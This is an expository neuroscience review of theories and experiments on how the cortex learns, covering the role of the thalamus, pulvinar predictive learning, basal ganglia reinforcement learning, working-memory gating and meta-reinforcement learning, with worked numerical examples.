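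In *Perirhinal input to auditory cortex supports memory-guided sensory perception*, Godenzini, Bjerre and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing what animals learned. Perirhinal activity in the auditory cortex increased as the animals learned to tell sounds apart. When the researchers activated the perirhinal fibres with light, the animals generalized too broadly. A signal that only permits learning wouldn't obviously have this effect. But the fibres also influenced how animals categorized sounds after learning, so they may have changed what the animals perceived at that moment rather than what their synapses stored.

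### Keeping a synapse marked until the result is known

In many tasks the result comes too late for any of these mechanisms. A rat that reaches for food may not taste it until a second or more after the neurons that guided its paw have stopped firing. One solution is an eligibility trace, a temporary mark left on a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. The synapse changes strength only if a confirming signal, such as dopamine, arrives before the mark fades.

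In a simple version, the mark e fades exponentially with a time constant τ, and the synapse changes in proportion to the reward prediction error δ:

e(t) = x · y · exp(−t/τ)

Δw = η · δ · e(t)

Suppose τ is 2 seconds, η is 0.1 and x · y is 1, and a reward arrives that is better than expected by 3. A synapse that was active one second earlier has a mark of 0.61 and strengthens by 0.18. One that was active six seconds earlier has a mark of 0.05 and strengthens by 0.015. If the result had been worse than expected by 3, the synapses would have weakened by these amounts.

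The same number reaches every synapse, but the changes differ because each synapse has its own mark. In this scheme, dopamine sets the direction of the change as well as permitting it. It doesn't specify which synapses change, but the cortex could work that out locally. This is the favourable case from Simon's analysis, in which a single number is broadcast from outside.

Such a rule can't distinguish synapses that helped from those that were merely active. If a thousand synapses were active just before a reward and only ten contributed to it, all thousand get the credit. Over many attempts, the ten will be active before a reward more reliably than the rest, so the rule works, but learning is slow in a large network.

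Dopamine could be the confirming signal in the motor cortex while an animal learns a skill. The striatum receives much more dopamine than the cortex, so removing dopamine throughout the brain would impair both structures and couldn't show what dopamine does in the cortex. A useful test has to remove dopamine from the motor cortex alone, and compare animals that are learning a movement with animals that already know it. Acetylcholine, another chemical that small groups of neurons release widely, is also a candidate. In the auditory cortex of adult animals, synapses from the thalamus can strengthen if experimenters reduce inhibition and activate fibres that release acetylcholine.

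Much of the evidence for marks that last for seconds comes from the hippocampus. In CA1, its output region, input from the entorhinal cortex triggers plateau potentials in the upper dendrites. These can change synapses that were active within several seconds of the plateau. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Yaeger and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, that describe a similar mechanism in layer 5 neocortical neurons.

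If those reports hold up, the neurons that send the cortex's output can connect events seconds apart. It is still unclear which signal triggers the change in layer 5. O'Reilly suggests that it comes from thalamic fibres that spread widely through layer 1, particularly those from the ventral anterior nucleus. The basal ganglia normally inhibit this nucleus and can release it, so they might be able to start a period of plasticity in the cortex without sending it any detailed information. This remains a proposal based on the wiring. O'Reilly also thinks that this fast plasticity only adjusts how the cortex uses its existing representations, and that a slower rule builds them. The changes in CA1 tend to be temporary, which is consistent with this view.

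### Rising and falling activity

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested a candidate for the slower rule, which comes from a theory that the cortex learns from the difference between a prediction and the outcome that follows. Write x₁ and y₁ for the activity of the sending and receiving neurons in the first 100 milliseconds, when the prediction is active, and x₂ and y₂ for their activity in the next 100, when the outcome is. The rule is

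Δw = x₂y₂ − x₁y₁

The researchers stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at either 25 or 50 pulses per second in each half of a 200-millisecond period. At the same time, they passed a current into the receiving neuron, weaker at 25 pulses per second and stronger at 50. They repeated this ten times, with pauses of 400 milliseconds, and measured the strength of the connection about half an hour later. The table counts low activity as 1 and high activity as 2, and compares the rule with one that depends on total joint activity. The measured values are averages with standard errors.

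| Pulses per second | Total joint activity | Change under the difference rule | Measured strength (1 = no change) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 5 | +3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The first two rows are the most convincing. The total planned stimulation was the same and only the order differed, yet the connection strengthened in one case and weakened in the other. The difference of 0.69 is almost four times its standard error of √(0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.18. A rule that depends only on total activity can't explain this.

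The evidence that constant activity has no effect is weaker. Synaptic strength was only 0.30 higher after the rising pattern than after the constant 25-pulse pattern, with a standard error of about 0.21, so the difference could easily be chance. The receiving neurons also often fired less than the researchers intended. Activity on the two sides of the synapse always rose or fell together, so it isn't clear what would happen if only one side changed.

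More importantly for the cortical algorithm, Jang and colleagues recorded from hippocampus rather than neocortex, using CA1 neurons in slices from mice 16 to 18 days old. O'Reilly, a coauthor, treats the result as support for his account of how the neocortex learns. Some of the result plausibly applies there, because the strengthening that Williams and Holtmaat found in touch cortex depends on NMDA receptors, as does much of the plasticity in CA1. But a similar receptor doesn't guarantee a similar learning rule, so the result can't count as a measurement of cortical learning until someone repeats the experiment in cortical slices.

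Even then, it would only show that a rise or fall in activity can instruct a synapse. An electrode and an injected current produced the rise in the experiment, but in a brain something else has to raise the activity of the right neurons at the right moment. According to the theory, the thalamus does much of this. The experiments on POm can't show whether it does, because the light and the electrode were always active over the same minute and at the same rhythm. It would be more informative to send the thalamic pulses in only the first or only the second half of each 200-millisecond period. If late pulses strengthened the connections from layer 4 and early pulses weakened them, that would show that the thalamic signal, which now looks permissive, carries instructions.

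## Models that put the thalamus inside the cortical learning rule

Some theorists think the thalamus does more than permit cortical learning. In 1991 the mathematician David Mumford proposed that each area of the cortex computes together with its own thalamic nucleus, and he likened the pulvinar, a higher-order nucleus that serves vision, to a blackboard. People who share a blackboard may solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, even though the board itself calculates nothing. The comparison doesn't explain how the cortex would learn from what is on the board.

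*Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues, 2020) presents the theory behind the Jang experiment on rising and falling activity. It describes the pulvinar as a screen onto which the cortex projects a prediction. The actual outcome then appears in the same place, and the cortex learns from the change.

### A prediction, then an outcome

Suppose someone is watching a ball roll across a table. Many layer 6 cells in the higher visual areas send weak signals to the pulvinar, where together they produce a prediction of the activity pattern that the ball should cause a moment later. The layer 5 cells that connect lower visual areas to the pulvinar stay silent for about 75 milliseconds, then fire a burst that replaces the prediction for about 25 milliseconds with the pattern that the ball actually caused. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex,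 one after the other. In his 2026 paper, O'Reilly lengthens the cycle to about 200 milliseconds, split equally between prediction and outcome.

No neuron in this scheme calculates the error. If the prediction was right, activity stays much the same when the outcome arrives. If it was wrong, some neurons become more active and others less, and their synapses change accordingly:

Δw = η · x · (y_outcome − y_prediction)

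Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron in each phase, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, x is 0.8 and the receiving neuron's activity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the synapse strengthens by 0.1 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.016. If the receiving neuron's activity falls from 0.6 to 0.4 instead, the synapse weakens by the same amount. The full rule also allows the sending neuron's activity to change. If that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the receiving neuron's activity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the synapse strengthens by 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.028.

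The rule also has to correct neurons that contributed to the prediction only indirectly. To do this, the theory relies on connected cortical areas exciting each other. Suppose that neurons A and B excite a prediction neuron through connections of strength 0.5 and 0.1, and that each connection back has the same strength as the forward one. When the outcome raises the prediction neuron's activity by 0.2, A's activity rises by about 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and B's by about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. In a simple network, these are also the errors that backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, would assign to A and B. In the brain the match could only be approximate, because signals pass back and forth many times and the connections in the two directions may differ in strength.

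The pulvinar therefore presents the prediction and the outcome in a form that makes them comparable, and the cortex does the credit assignment, working out which of its connections contributed to the error. O'Reilly and colleagues point to several features of the pulvinar that suit this role. Each of its neurons probably gets only one to six of the strong layer 5 inputs, and the neurons don't excite one another, so the outcome arrives almost unmixed. The layer 5 synapses also seem not to change with experience, which would keep the outcome accurate, while the layer 6 synapses have the receptors needed for learning.

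A synapse would still need some way to detect whether activity has risen or fallen. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes compete inside it, CaMKII, which strengthens the synapse, and DAPK1, which weakens it. Both respond to calcium. If CaMKII responds faster, which is still an assumption, the balance between them will depend on the order of events. Suppose that the joint activity of two neurons is 1 in the first half of a cycle and 4 in the second. A fast average, representing CaMKII, gives the second half 80 per cent of the weight and comes to 3.4. A slow average, representing DAPK1, weights the halves equally and comes to 2.5. The fast average is higher by 0.9, so the synapse strengthens. In the reverse order, the fast average is 1.6 and the slow one is still 2.5, so the synapse weakens. If activity stays at 4 throughout, both averages are 4 and the synapse doesn't change.

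If the theory is right, the cortex needs the thalamus to learn, but the thalamus's role is simple. An engineer could imitate the pulvinar with a set of units that display the cortex's prediction of its next input and then a copy of that input, taken from a lower cortical area. The copy could come from a recording, but the prediction couldn't, because it changes as the cortex learns and as the synapses from layer 6 to the pulvinar change. A model of the cortical sheet alone would lack the well-timed change in activity that its synapses learn from.

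### What the simulations learned

O'Reilly and colleagues first tested the theory on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. The grammar allowed two equally likely letters at every step, and most letters could occur at two different points in it, so the model had to remember earlier letters to know what could come next. It learned to predict only permitted letters after about 20 rounds of 25 strings.

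Their main simulation was much larger, with about 48,000 neurons, going by the layer sizes they list. Its layers represented visual areas and the matching parts of the pulvinar. The input was short films of 156 objects from 20 categories, such as cars, staplers and traffic cones. In each eight-frame film, the object moved and turned while the model's simulated eye jumped to a new position every other frame. The model received a copy of each eye-movement command, and its only task was to predict the next frame. A typical run had 1,000 rounds of 512 frames, or about 14 hours of viewing at ten frames per second.

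Although the model received no object labels, its highest layer came to respond similarly to objects with similar overall shapes, which the researchers sorted into five groups: pyramid-shaped, tall, round, boxy and wide. It also responded similarly to different views of the same object, with an average correlation of 0.90. Thirty people judged which objects looked alike from images as coarse as the model's, and their judgments fitted the same five groups.

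The grouping is less clear-cut than this suggests, because the researchers chose the five groups partly by eye. When a computer adjusted the groups to best fit the model's activity, the tall and round groups shrank to one object each, although the fit improved only slightly. The difference between the highest layer's similarities and those in the raw image is a more secure result, because it doesn't depend on how anyone sorts the objects.

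The researchers also trained a version with the same layers by ordinary backpropagation. It predicted the next frame more accurately, but its highest layer formed only two broad groups, which closely followed similarities in the image. Better prediction therefore doesn't automatically produce more useful categories. The comparison doesn't establish that the thalamus produces them, because the backpropagation version also lacked two-way excitation, competition through inhibition and a Hebbian component, which strengthens synapses between neurons that are active together. Both versions had the same pulvinar layers, which served as the output of the backpropagation version.

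The original model's highest layer formed much weaker categories when the predicting cells received the current frame, because the model could then copy the answer instead of predicting it. Damaging the pathway that tracks an object's position had a similar effect. Reducing the Hebbian component by 20 per cent also impaired the categories, and removing it stopped the model from learning anything. O'Reilly later dismissed Hebbian learning as a general account of the cortex because it can't train a network with many layers. That may be right, but his own model needed it alongside the error signal, so an engineer who copied only the difference rule might build a model that learns nothing.

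The researchers also improved the model's learning by turning it off during the first frame of each film, which was unpredictable. They suggest that in the brain, a connection from the pulvinar to the cells that release substances such as dopamine might control the speed of learning in this way. If so, a reconstruction of the learning algorithm would have to specify when to learn as well as what to learn from.

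### Does the pulvinar work like a screen?

The theory conflicts with the standard view, held by Sherman and Guillery, that fibres from layer 6 only modulate thalamic neurons. If that is right, these fibres couldn't produce a prediction on the pulvinar while the layer 5 cells are silent. O'Reilly and colleagues reply that pulvinar neurons in awake animals fire continuously, which they wouldn't do if brief layer 5 bursts were their only driving input. This argument is reasonable, but the pulvinar also gets input from the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which may cause some of the steady firing. Silencing the layer 5 cells would directly test whether layer 6 alone can produce a detailed pattern in the pulvinar.

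Some evidence suggests that the pulvinar is active ahead of events. Barczak and colleagues (2018) played monkeys a sound pattern hidden in noise and found that the auditory part of the pulvinar responded predictively, before the primary auditory cortex did. This fits the theory, but they didn't record from the deep layers of the higher auditory areas, so the prediction could have come from somewhere else.

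Even if the theory is correct, it may not apply equally to the whole cortex. The eyes and ears don't send signals to the first-order nuclei in alternating bursts and pauses, so these nuclei have no quiet period in which a prediction could appear alone. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore expect the primary sensory areas to learn mostly by Hebbian rules, with some indirect error signals from the pulvinar. On this account, someone who studied only the primary visual cortex could find a learning rule that needs no teaching signal from the thalamus and wrongly assume that it applies to every other area.

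### The Thousand Brains Theory adds the thalamus

Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory gives the thalamus a different role, and until recently gave it none. In the earlier version, each cortical column learns models of whole objects by combining sensation with movement. A column with input from one fingertip stores what the fingertip feels at each location on a mug, such as a smooth curve on the side and an edge at the top. Layer 4 represents the sensation, layer 6 the fingertip's location on the mug, and layer 3 the mug itself. Columns with different inputs then use direct cortical connections to agree on the object. This version suited anyone who hoped to rebuild the cortex alone, but Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't explain what the thalamus was for.

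Their 2025 paper, revised in August 2026, starts from a problem the earlier version left open. If someone tilts their head by 20 degrees while reading, the letters fall on the retina at a new angle, and the eyes have to move diagonally relative to the head to follow the line. A column that learned its letters upright would receive the wrong features and movements, yet people can still read. The paper proposes that relay cells in the thalamus rotate both signals into the object's own frame of reference before they reach the column. In this proposal, cells in layer 6b, the deepest part of the cortex, signal how far to rotate them.

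To see how this could work, imagine one light-sensitive patch with a cell in the centre and six cells in a ring around it, numbered 1 to 6. Each relay cell can receive from several of them but passes on only one at a time:

o_k = i_(k+r)

Here o_k is the output of relay cell k, i is the activity of the sensory cells, and r is the rotation in steps of 60 degrees. Cell numbers return to 1 after 6. A vertical line activates sensory cells 1 and 4. If the eye rotates by one step, the same line activates cells 2 and 5. Setting r to 1 connects relay cell 1 to sensory cell 2 and relay cell 4 to sensory cell 5, so the column still gets the pattern for a vertical line. Relay cells could learn these connections if they stayed active during a head movement and strengthened their links with whichever sensory cells became active next.

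Hawkins and colleagues cite two findings in support of their proposal. The first is that many relay cells have synapses from several cells in the retina, as the proposal requires. However, each of these relay cells still seems to pass on signals from only one retinal cell. The proposal therefore needs a mechanism that switches off most of the strong inputs while leaving one on, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that neurons don't normally behave this way. The second finding is that when monkeys were tilted, some neurons in the primary visual cortex kept responding to an edge at the same angle in the world, although its angle on the retina had changed. This shows that something compensates for tilt at an early stage, but because the neurons were in the cortex, the compensation could have happened there rather than in the thalamus.

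The theory's account of movement raises a further doubt about whether the rotation needs a thalamus. A column plans movements relative to the object, and something has to convert them back into movements relative to the body. The paper places this reverse rotation in layer 5 of the cortex. If cortical cells can rotate outgoing signals, it isn't obvious why they couldn't rotate incoming ones.

Higher-order nuclei have a harder task in the theory, which is to work out how one object is turned relative to another. Suppose a logo appears to the eye at 50 degrees and the mug it is printed on at 20 degrees. The logo's angle relative to the mug is 50 − 20 = 30 degrees. If the mug turns by another 40 degrees, the angles become 90 and 60, but the difference is still 30, so the difference is worth remembering. One column represents the logo and another the mug, and fibres from both meet in the thalamus,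 which might do the subtraction. Hawkins and colleagues have no detailed circuit for this yet. They also suggest that the thalamus compares sizes, but they call this a best guess.

In this theory, the cortex needs the thalamus both to operate and to learn well. Without it, a column couldn't recognize a rotated letter and would store features at the wrong angles. But the learning rule itself stays in the cortex, where columns link sensations to locations through local changes, with no error signal passing through the thalamus. Rotation is well understood and takes only a few lines of code, so an engineer wouldn't have to copy the relay cells. The theory also leaves out the striatum, so it doesn't explain how rewards influence what the columns do. The paper calls the connections to the striatum undoubtedly important but outside its scope.

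### Choosing which part of the cortex learns

In the frontal cortex, the thalamus may provide context. Dehghani and Wimmer (2018), in *A computational perspective of the role of Thalamus in cognition*, ask why a prefrontal network with rich internal connections would need the mediodorsal nucleus, a part of the thalamus whose neurons don't excite one another. They propose that it adds flexibility. The same cue can call for different actions in different situations, and the thalamus would help the prefrontal cortex select the activity pattern that suits each one. This fits the mouse experiments in which mediodorsal activity reflected which set of cues was in use but not which rule to follow.

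Dehghani and Wimmer are mainly concerned with how the cortex operates, but a context signal could also affect learning. Suppose that an animal learns to go left at a tone in one room and right at the same tone in another. If the same synapses change in both rooms, each lesson partly erases the other. If the thalamus makes a different group of prefrontal neurons active in each room, most of the changes will fall on different synapses. In the simple Hebbian rule, this would mean multiplying the change by a factor c, which is 1 for neurons that belong to the current context and 0 for the rest:

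Δw = c · η · x · y

This factor carries more information than a permissive signal that switches learning on for a whole region, because it has to select the right neurons. It carries much less than the corrections in O'Reilly's theory, because it doesn't determine whether each synapse strengthens or weakens. Something would still have to identify the current situation, as with the context signal in the mouse experiments, and the context models assign that part of the computation to the thalamus.

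### Keeping the error inside the cortex

In other theories, the cortex also learns from failed predictions but doesn't need the thalamus to present the predictions. The best known is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999. In their model, a higher area sends its prediction down to a lower one, where neurons subtract it from the signal that arrived and send only the difference back up. A signal of 0.6 and a prediction of 0.4 give an error neuron an activity of 0.2. With the same sender and learning speed as in O'Reilly's example, the synapse again changes by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016. Two theories could therefore predict the same change in strength at every synapse even if only one of them requires the thalamus to compute it.

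O'Reilly and colleagues raise several objections to the idea that dedicated neurons signal prediction errors. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so the cortex would need a second set of error neurons for outcomes weaker than expected, or would have to represent errors as departures from a normal firing rate that is already low. If only errors travelled upwards, higher areas would have little direct information about the object, yet neurons there respond strongly to faces and other objects. Neurons also often respond in much the same way before an expected image appears as they do to the image itself, whereas an error neuron should be inhibited before the image appears.

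These objections count most against the simplest version of predictive coding. In other versions, ordinary neurons represent the object alongside the error neurons. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that such changes avoid some of the problems, but worry that a theory this adjustable becomes hard to disprove. Supporters of predictive coding mainly cite evidence that the brain usually responds less to expected images than to surprising ones. O'Reilly's group attributes this to adaptation, because neurons that were already active during a correct prediction have become less responsive by the time the outcome arrives. Both explanations fit the evidence. The effect is clearer in brain scans than in recordings from single neurons, though finding it in single neurons would be better evidence for error neurons.

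The cortical slices that learned an interval between two lights support predictive coding more. They had no thalamus, yet some of their neurons responded to a missing light as if it were an error. Nobody has shown that these responses contributed to the learning, so they may be only a by-product of it.

In dendritic error models, a cortical output neuron's firing represents the current input while the voltage in its upper branches represents the error, so no separate error neurons are needed. Nearby inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that normally arrives from higher areas. If the feedback matches expectations, excitation and inhibition in the upper branches balance; otherwise, the remaining voltage determines how the synapses lower down change. This makes good use of real anatomy, but the thalamus also sends fibres to the upper branches. A model that attributes all of the feedback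 there to the cortex therefore leaves out an input that bears directly on whether cortical learning can be understood without the thalamus.

Predictive coding can also give the thalamus a role. Pennartz and colleagues (2019) suggested that the pulvinar takes part in a version with separate error neurons. Whether a model codes errors in separate neurons or as changes over time is therefore partly independent of where the computation happens.

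### Silencing the thalamus only during learning

An experiment could help to separate these theories by silencing a higher-order nucleus while an animal learns something new, then testing the animal with the nucleus working again. The mechanisms imply different results:

| Theory | What the higher-order thalamus provides | What the animal should learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly and colleagues | The prediction and then the outcome | Little about what comes next in a new sequence |
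| Hawkins and colleagues | The angle of one object relative to another | That a mug has a logo, but not how the logo is turned |
| Context models | A selection of neurons for each situation | One rule, which a second rule then disrupts |
| Predictive coding within the cortex | Nothing essential to the error | The new sequence, if the cortex stays active enough |
| Dendritic error models within the cortex | Nothing essential to the error | The new sequence, if the cortex stays active enough |

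This test is close to the experiment in which inhibiting POm stopped a mouse's cortical responses to its whiskers from growing stronger. That result is evidence against the claim that cortical plasticity needs nothing from the higher-order thalamus. But the whiskers moved in a steady rhythm and the mouse had no task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strengthening depended on an error signal or on the extra excitation that POm provides.

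The same ambiguity would affect a simple version of the test in the visual system. O'Reilly and colleagues don't expect inactivating the pulvinar to reveal much, because it has large effects on cortical activity and disrupts attention. Dehghani and Wimmer describe one experiment in which inactivation reduced activity in the primary visual cortex, and another in which it increased the slow rhythms that accompany inattention and sleep. An animal in that state might learn poorly whichever theory is correct.

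O'Reilly's group proposes more selective tests. Stopping layer 5 cells from bursting early in an animal's life should impair learning in the connected parts of the cortex. Another test is to block changes in the synapses from layer 6 to the pulvinar at the same age. Age matters because the models learn the basic regularities of vision very quickly, so most of that learning could be over before an experiment on adults begins. Adults would need something new to learn, such as films in which gravity works differently, and the group recommends recording from the pulvinar and visual cortex instead of relying on behaviour, because other brain areas could also improve behaviour.

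An experiment could also silence the pulvinar during only one half of each cycle, either the prediction phase or the outcome phase. Suppose that losing pulvinar input during the outcome phase lowers a cortical neuron's activity from 0.4 to 0.1. Under O'Reilly's rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, a synapse with a sender activity of 0.8 would weaken by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024, so the animal would start to lose predictions it had already learned. If the pulvinar were silenced during the prediction phase instead, the neuron's activity would rise when the outcome arrived, and the same synapse would strengthen. If the pulvinar only keeps the cortex excitable, the choice of phase should matter much less. The experiment would be difficult because the light used to silence the pulvinar would have to stay in step with a rhythm that, according to the theory, shifts whenever something unexpected happens.

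## Models that treat the basal ganglia and hippocampus as separate learners

O'Reilly's theory puts part of the cortical learning rule in the thalamus. In other theories, each brain structure has its own complete learning rule and affects the others only through the signals they exchange. If these theories are right, researchers could work out the cortical rule first and study the basal ganglia and hippocampus later.

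### Three structures, three kinds of learning

The clearest theory of this kind is in Doya's (1999) *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia*. Neuroscientists had long thought that the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, dealt only with movement. By the late 1990s there was growing evidence that both also take part in other tasks. Doya therefore asked how each structure learns, instead of looking for a separate purpose for each.

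| Structure | Kind of learning | Teaching signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Supervised | An error for each output, with a size and a direction |
| Basal ganglia | Reinforcement | One number for how good the result was |
| Cortex | Unsupervised | None |

A tennis player can learn in all three ways. When a serve lands 20 centimetres too far left, the player can see both the size and the direction of the error. Winning the point shows only that something went well. After watching hundreds of serves, the player can tell different kinds of spin apart, even if nobody names them or keeps score.

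Doya bases this argument on differences in wiring and synapses. In the cerebellum, each Purkinje cell, a large neuron, receives about 200,000 fibres that carry information about the current situation and one fibre that seems to carry an error signal. When both kinds of fibre are active together, the synapses from the first kind weaken. In the striatum, when a cortical fibre and the neuron it contacts are active together, their synapse normally weakens, but it strengthens if a burst of dopamine also arrives. In the cortex, synapses strengthen when the neurons they connect are active together, and an animal's early visual experience affects what its visual neurons respond to.

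For a single cortical neuron, the unsupervised rule that Doya gives as an example comes down to

Δw = η · y · (x − y · w)

Here x is the input, y is the neuron's activity, w is the strength of the synapse, η is the learning rate, and y · w is the neuron's reconstruction of the input. If x is 0.8, y is 1, w is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the synapse strengthens by 0.1 × 1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. It stops strengthening when w reaches 0.8, because the reconstruction then matches the input. The formula has no term for a reward, a correct answer or another brain structure, so an engineer could program it without knowing anything about the basal ganglia.

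It is less clear that the whole cortex learns this way. The experiments on cortical synapses that Doya cites used visual cortex, and even O'Reilly expects the primary sensory areas to learn mostly without a teaching signal. The brain scans Doya reviewed are also hard to interpret. In four of five studies, the basal ganglia were active in people who unknowingly learned a sequence of button presses, although the task didn't require trial and error. When people had to find the sequence by trial and error, only one of four studies reported activity there, while three reported it in the prefrontal cortex. Doya suggests that people who search for a sequence use the cortex and cerebellum to predict what each press will do. That is plausible, but it means these scans can't show which structure learns from rewards.

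Doya also assumed that the basal ganglia and cerebellum have no direct connections and so communicate only through the cortex. *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018) reviews later evidence that the two are connected below the cortex. Each could still have its own learning rule, but recordings from the cortex alone would miss some of the signals between them.

### Learning from reward in the basal ganglia

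The usual model of the basal ganglia adds one term to the reward prediction error from the example of the diner:

δ = r + γ · V_next − V_current

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 10 always follows. The discount is 0.9, and after each trial the learner corrects half of its error about the light's value. The error when the light comes on is 0.9 times the light's value, because the learner expected nothing just before. The error when the juice arrives is 10 minus the light's value.

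| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| After many | 10 | 9 | 0 |

If the juice then doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys got juice unexpectedly. After training, the neurons fired at the light instead, and their activity dropped below normal if the juice didn't come.

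The fit isn't perfect. In the table, the error at the light grows exactly as fast as the error at the juice falls. In real recordings the response to the light grows faster, as *Big picture of phasic dopamine* points out, and some dopamine neurons also respond to unpleasant events. Kawato and Samejima write in *Efficient reinforcement learning* that nobody knows how the brain computes the error. Someone studying the cortex can take the error as given for now, but a working reconstruction would need some way to produce it.

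In the model, the same error trains two parts of the striatum. The critic learns the value of each situation, as in the table. The actor chooses what to do, and some randomness in its choices lets it discover better ones. Its rule is

Δw = η · δ · (u − ū) · x

where x is the activity of a cortical input, u is how strongly the actor has just produced an action, and ū is how strongly it usually does. Suppose that η is 0.1, x is 1, and the actor happens to produce an action at 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5. If the result is better than expected by 3, the connection strengthens by 0.1 × 3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.06, so the action becomes more likely in that situation. If the result is worse than expected by 3, the connection weakens by the same amount.

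The actor and critic can learn only about situations that the cortex distinguishes. If the cortex represents red and green traffic lights in the same way, x is the same for both, and reward cannot teach the actor to stop only at red. In Doya's model, the cortex therefore supplies a good description of the situation. This makes the basal ganglia depend on the cortex, but that dependence does not prevent rebuilding the cortex alone.

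### How an unsupervised cortex learns what matters

An unsupervised learner picks up whatever is common in its input, useful or not. Yet after training, the cortex represents the sights and movements that lead to rewards. In *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems*, Wang and Halassa (2021) ask how this is possible if the cortex has no teaching signal.

The cortex does receive some dopamine, but dopamine levels there probably change too slowly for the actor's rule. In the striatum, a transporter protein quickly removes dopamine, so a burst can reinforce what the animal has just done without also reinforcing what it does next. The cortex has little of this transporter, so dopamine may linger too long to reinforce one action alone.

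Wang and Halassa discuss an explanation like the one for the finches' pitch corrections, in which the basal ganglia activate the right neurons and a Hebbian rule stores the result. Suppose a tone should lead to a lever press. At first, the cortical neuron for the tone, with an activity of 1, raises the activity of the neuron for pressing to only 0.2. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the synapse between them strengthens by 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02 each time. If the basal ganglia have learned that pressing is rewarded and raise the pressing neuron's activity to 0.9, the synapse strengthens by 0.09 each time. The cortical rule has no reward term, but it now stores the rewarded response 4.5 times as fast.

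The two learning rules remain separate in this account, but the basal ganglia help determine which cortical synapses change because they influence which neurons are active. A model cortex with the Hebbian rule but no basal ganglia would learn common responses instead of successful ones.

Wang and Halassa think the cortex does more than store what the basal ganglia have already learned, because a mere copy would be of little use. They propose that the thalamus signals to the cortex which context applies, as in the context models, but that the basal ganglia select the signal. Someone who moves from the United States to Britain has to look right instead of left before crossing the road, but shouldn't forget the old habit. Connections from the cortex to the thalamus would quickly learn which country's rule applies, while slower changes within the cortex would capture what the two situations share.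 If so, the cortex would need the thalamus and basal ganglia to use these habits as well as to learn them.

### A gate for working memory

Working memory, which keeps information in mind for a short time, poses a different problem. A traveller who hears that her train leaves from platform 4 has to remember the number while ignoring others, but replace it at once if the platform changes. O'Reilly and Frank, in *Making working memory work* (2006), built a model that divides this job between two structures. The prefrontal cortex holds the information, and the basal ganglia act as a gate that determines when new information replaces it. In simplified form:

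m_new = g · x + (1 − g) · m_old

Here m is what the prefrontal cortex holds, x is the new information, and g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. When the traveller hears "platform 4", the gate opens and m becomes 4. When she hears that the train is 7 minutes late, the gate stays shut and m remains 4. When the platform changes to 9, the gate opens again and m becomes 9. If the gate were stuck open, she would remember only the last number she heard, and if it were stuck shut after the first announcement, she would go to platform 4 and miss her train.

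Dopamine trains the gate by strengthening the connections in the striatum that opened it when opening it leads to a better result than expected. O'Reilly and Frank wanted to explain how the brain controls its own working memory without assuming a homunculus, a little person in the head who makes decisions. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model* explains that the gate can update different groups of prefrontal neurons separately, and that the complete system works well only after enough practice.

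In this model, the prefrontal cortex depends on the basal ganglia to operate, because it needs the gate to update its contents. But the signal is simple. Even if each of the estimated 20,000 loops in the human frontal cortex had its own gate, the basal ganglia would send only 20,000 open-or-shut signals at a time, and none would specify what to remember. An engineer could probably replace the basal ganglia with another program that learns when to open the gates.

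The model may also overstate how much the prefrontal cortex can do alone, because it has prefrontal neurons hold the information. In the licking experiment, activity in the frontal cortex collapsed without the thalamus. If people hold a platform number in mind the same way, the thalamus must contribute while the gate is shut, though it might only supply steady excitation.

### Learning while the connections stay fixed

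Plain reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error from a single number, takes a long time. Kawato and Samejima consider it much too slow to be a plausible model of the brain. A person who has played many card games can pick up a new one in a few rounds.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that the dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex until it becomes a fast learning system in its own right. The researchers tested the idea by recreating six neuroscience experiments on a computer (DeepMind, 2018). A recurrent network, whose neurons send signals back to one another, represented the prefrontal cortex. A standard reinforcement learning program adjusted its connections, as dopamine might do in the brain. Each experiment consisted of many tasks that shared the same principles but differed in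 their details.

In one task, the network had to choose between two unfamiliar pictures, only one of which earned a reward. It learned to choose much as animals had, and according to VentureBeat's *Google's DeepMind is using neural nets to explore dopamine's role in learning*, it still did so when the researchers froze its connection strengths.

A network with frozen connections can learn because its activity can carry information from one choice to the next. Suppose training has set the connections so that the network repeats its choice after a reward and switches after a failure. Given two new pictures, only one of which is rewarded, it is right half the time on its first choice and always right afterwards. Over six choices it averages (0.5 + 5)/6, or about 92 per cent correct. It forgets which picture is rewarded once its activity moves on to the next pair.

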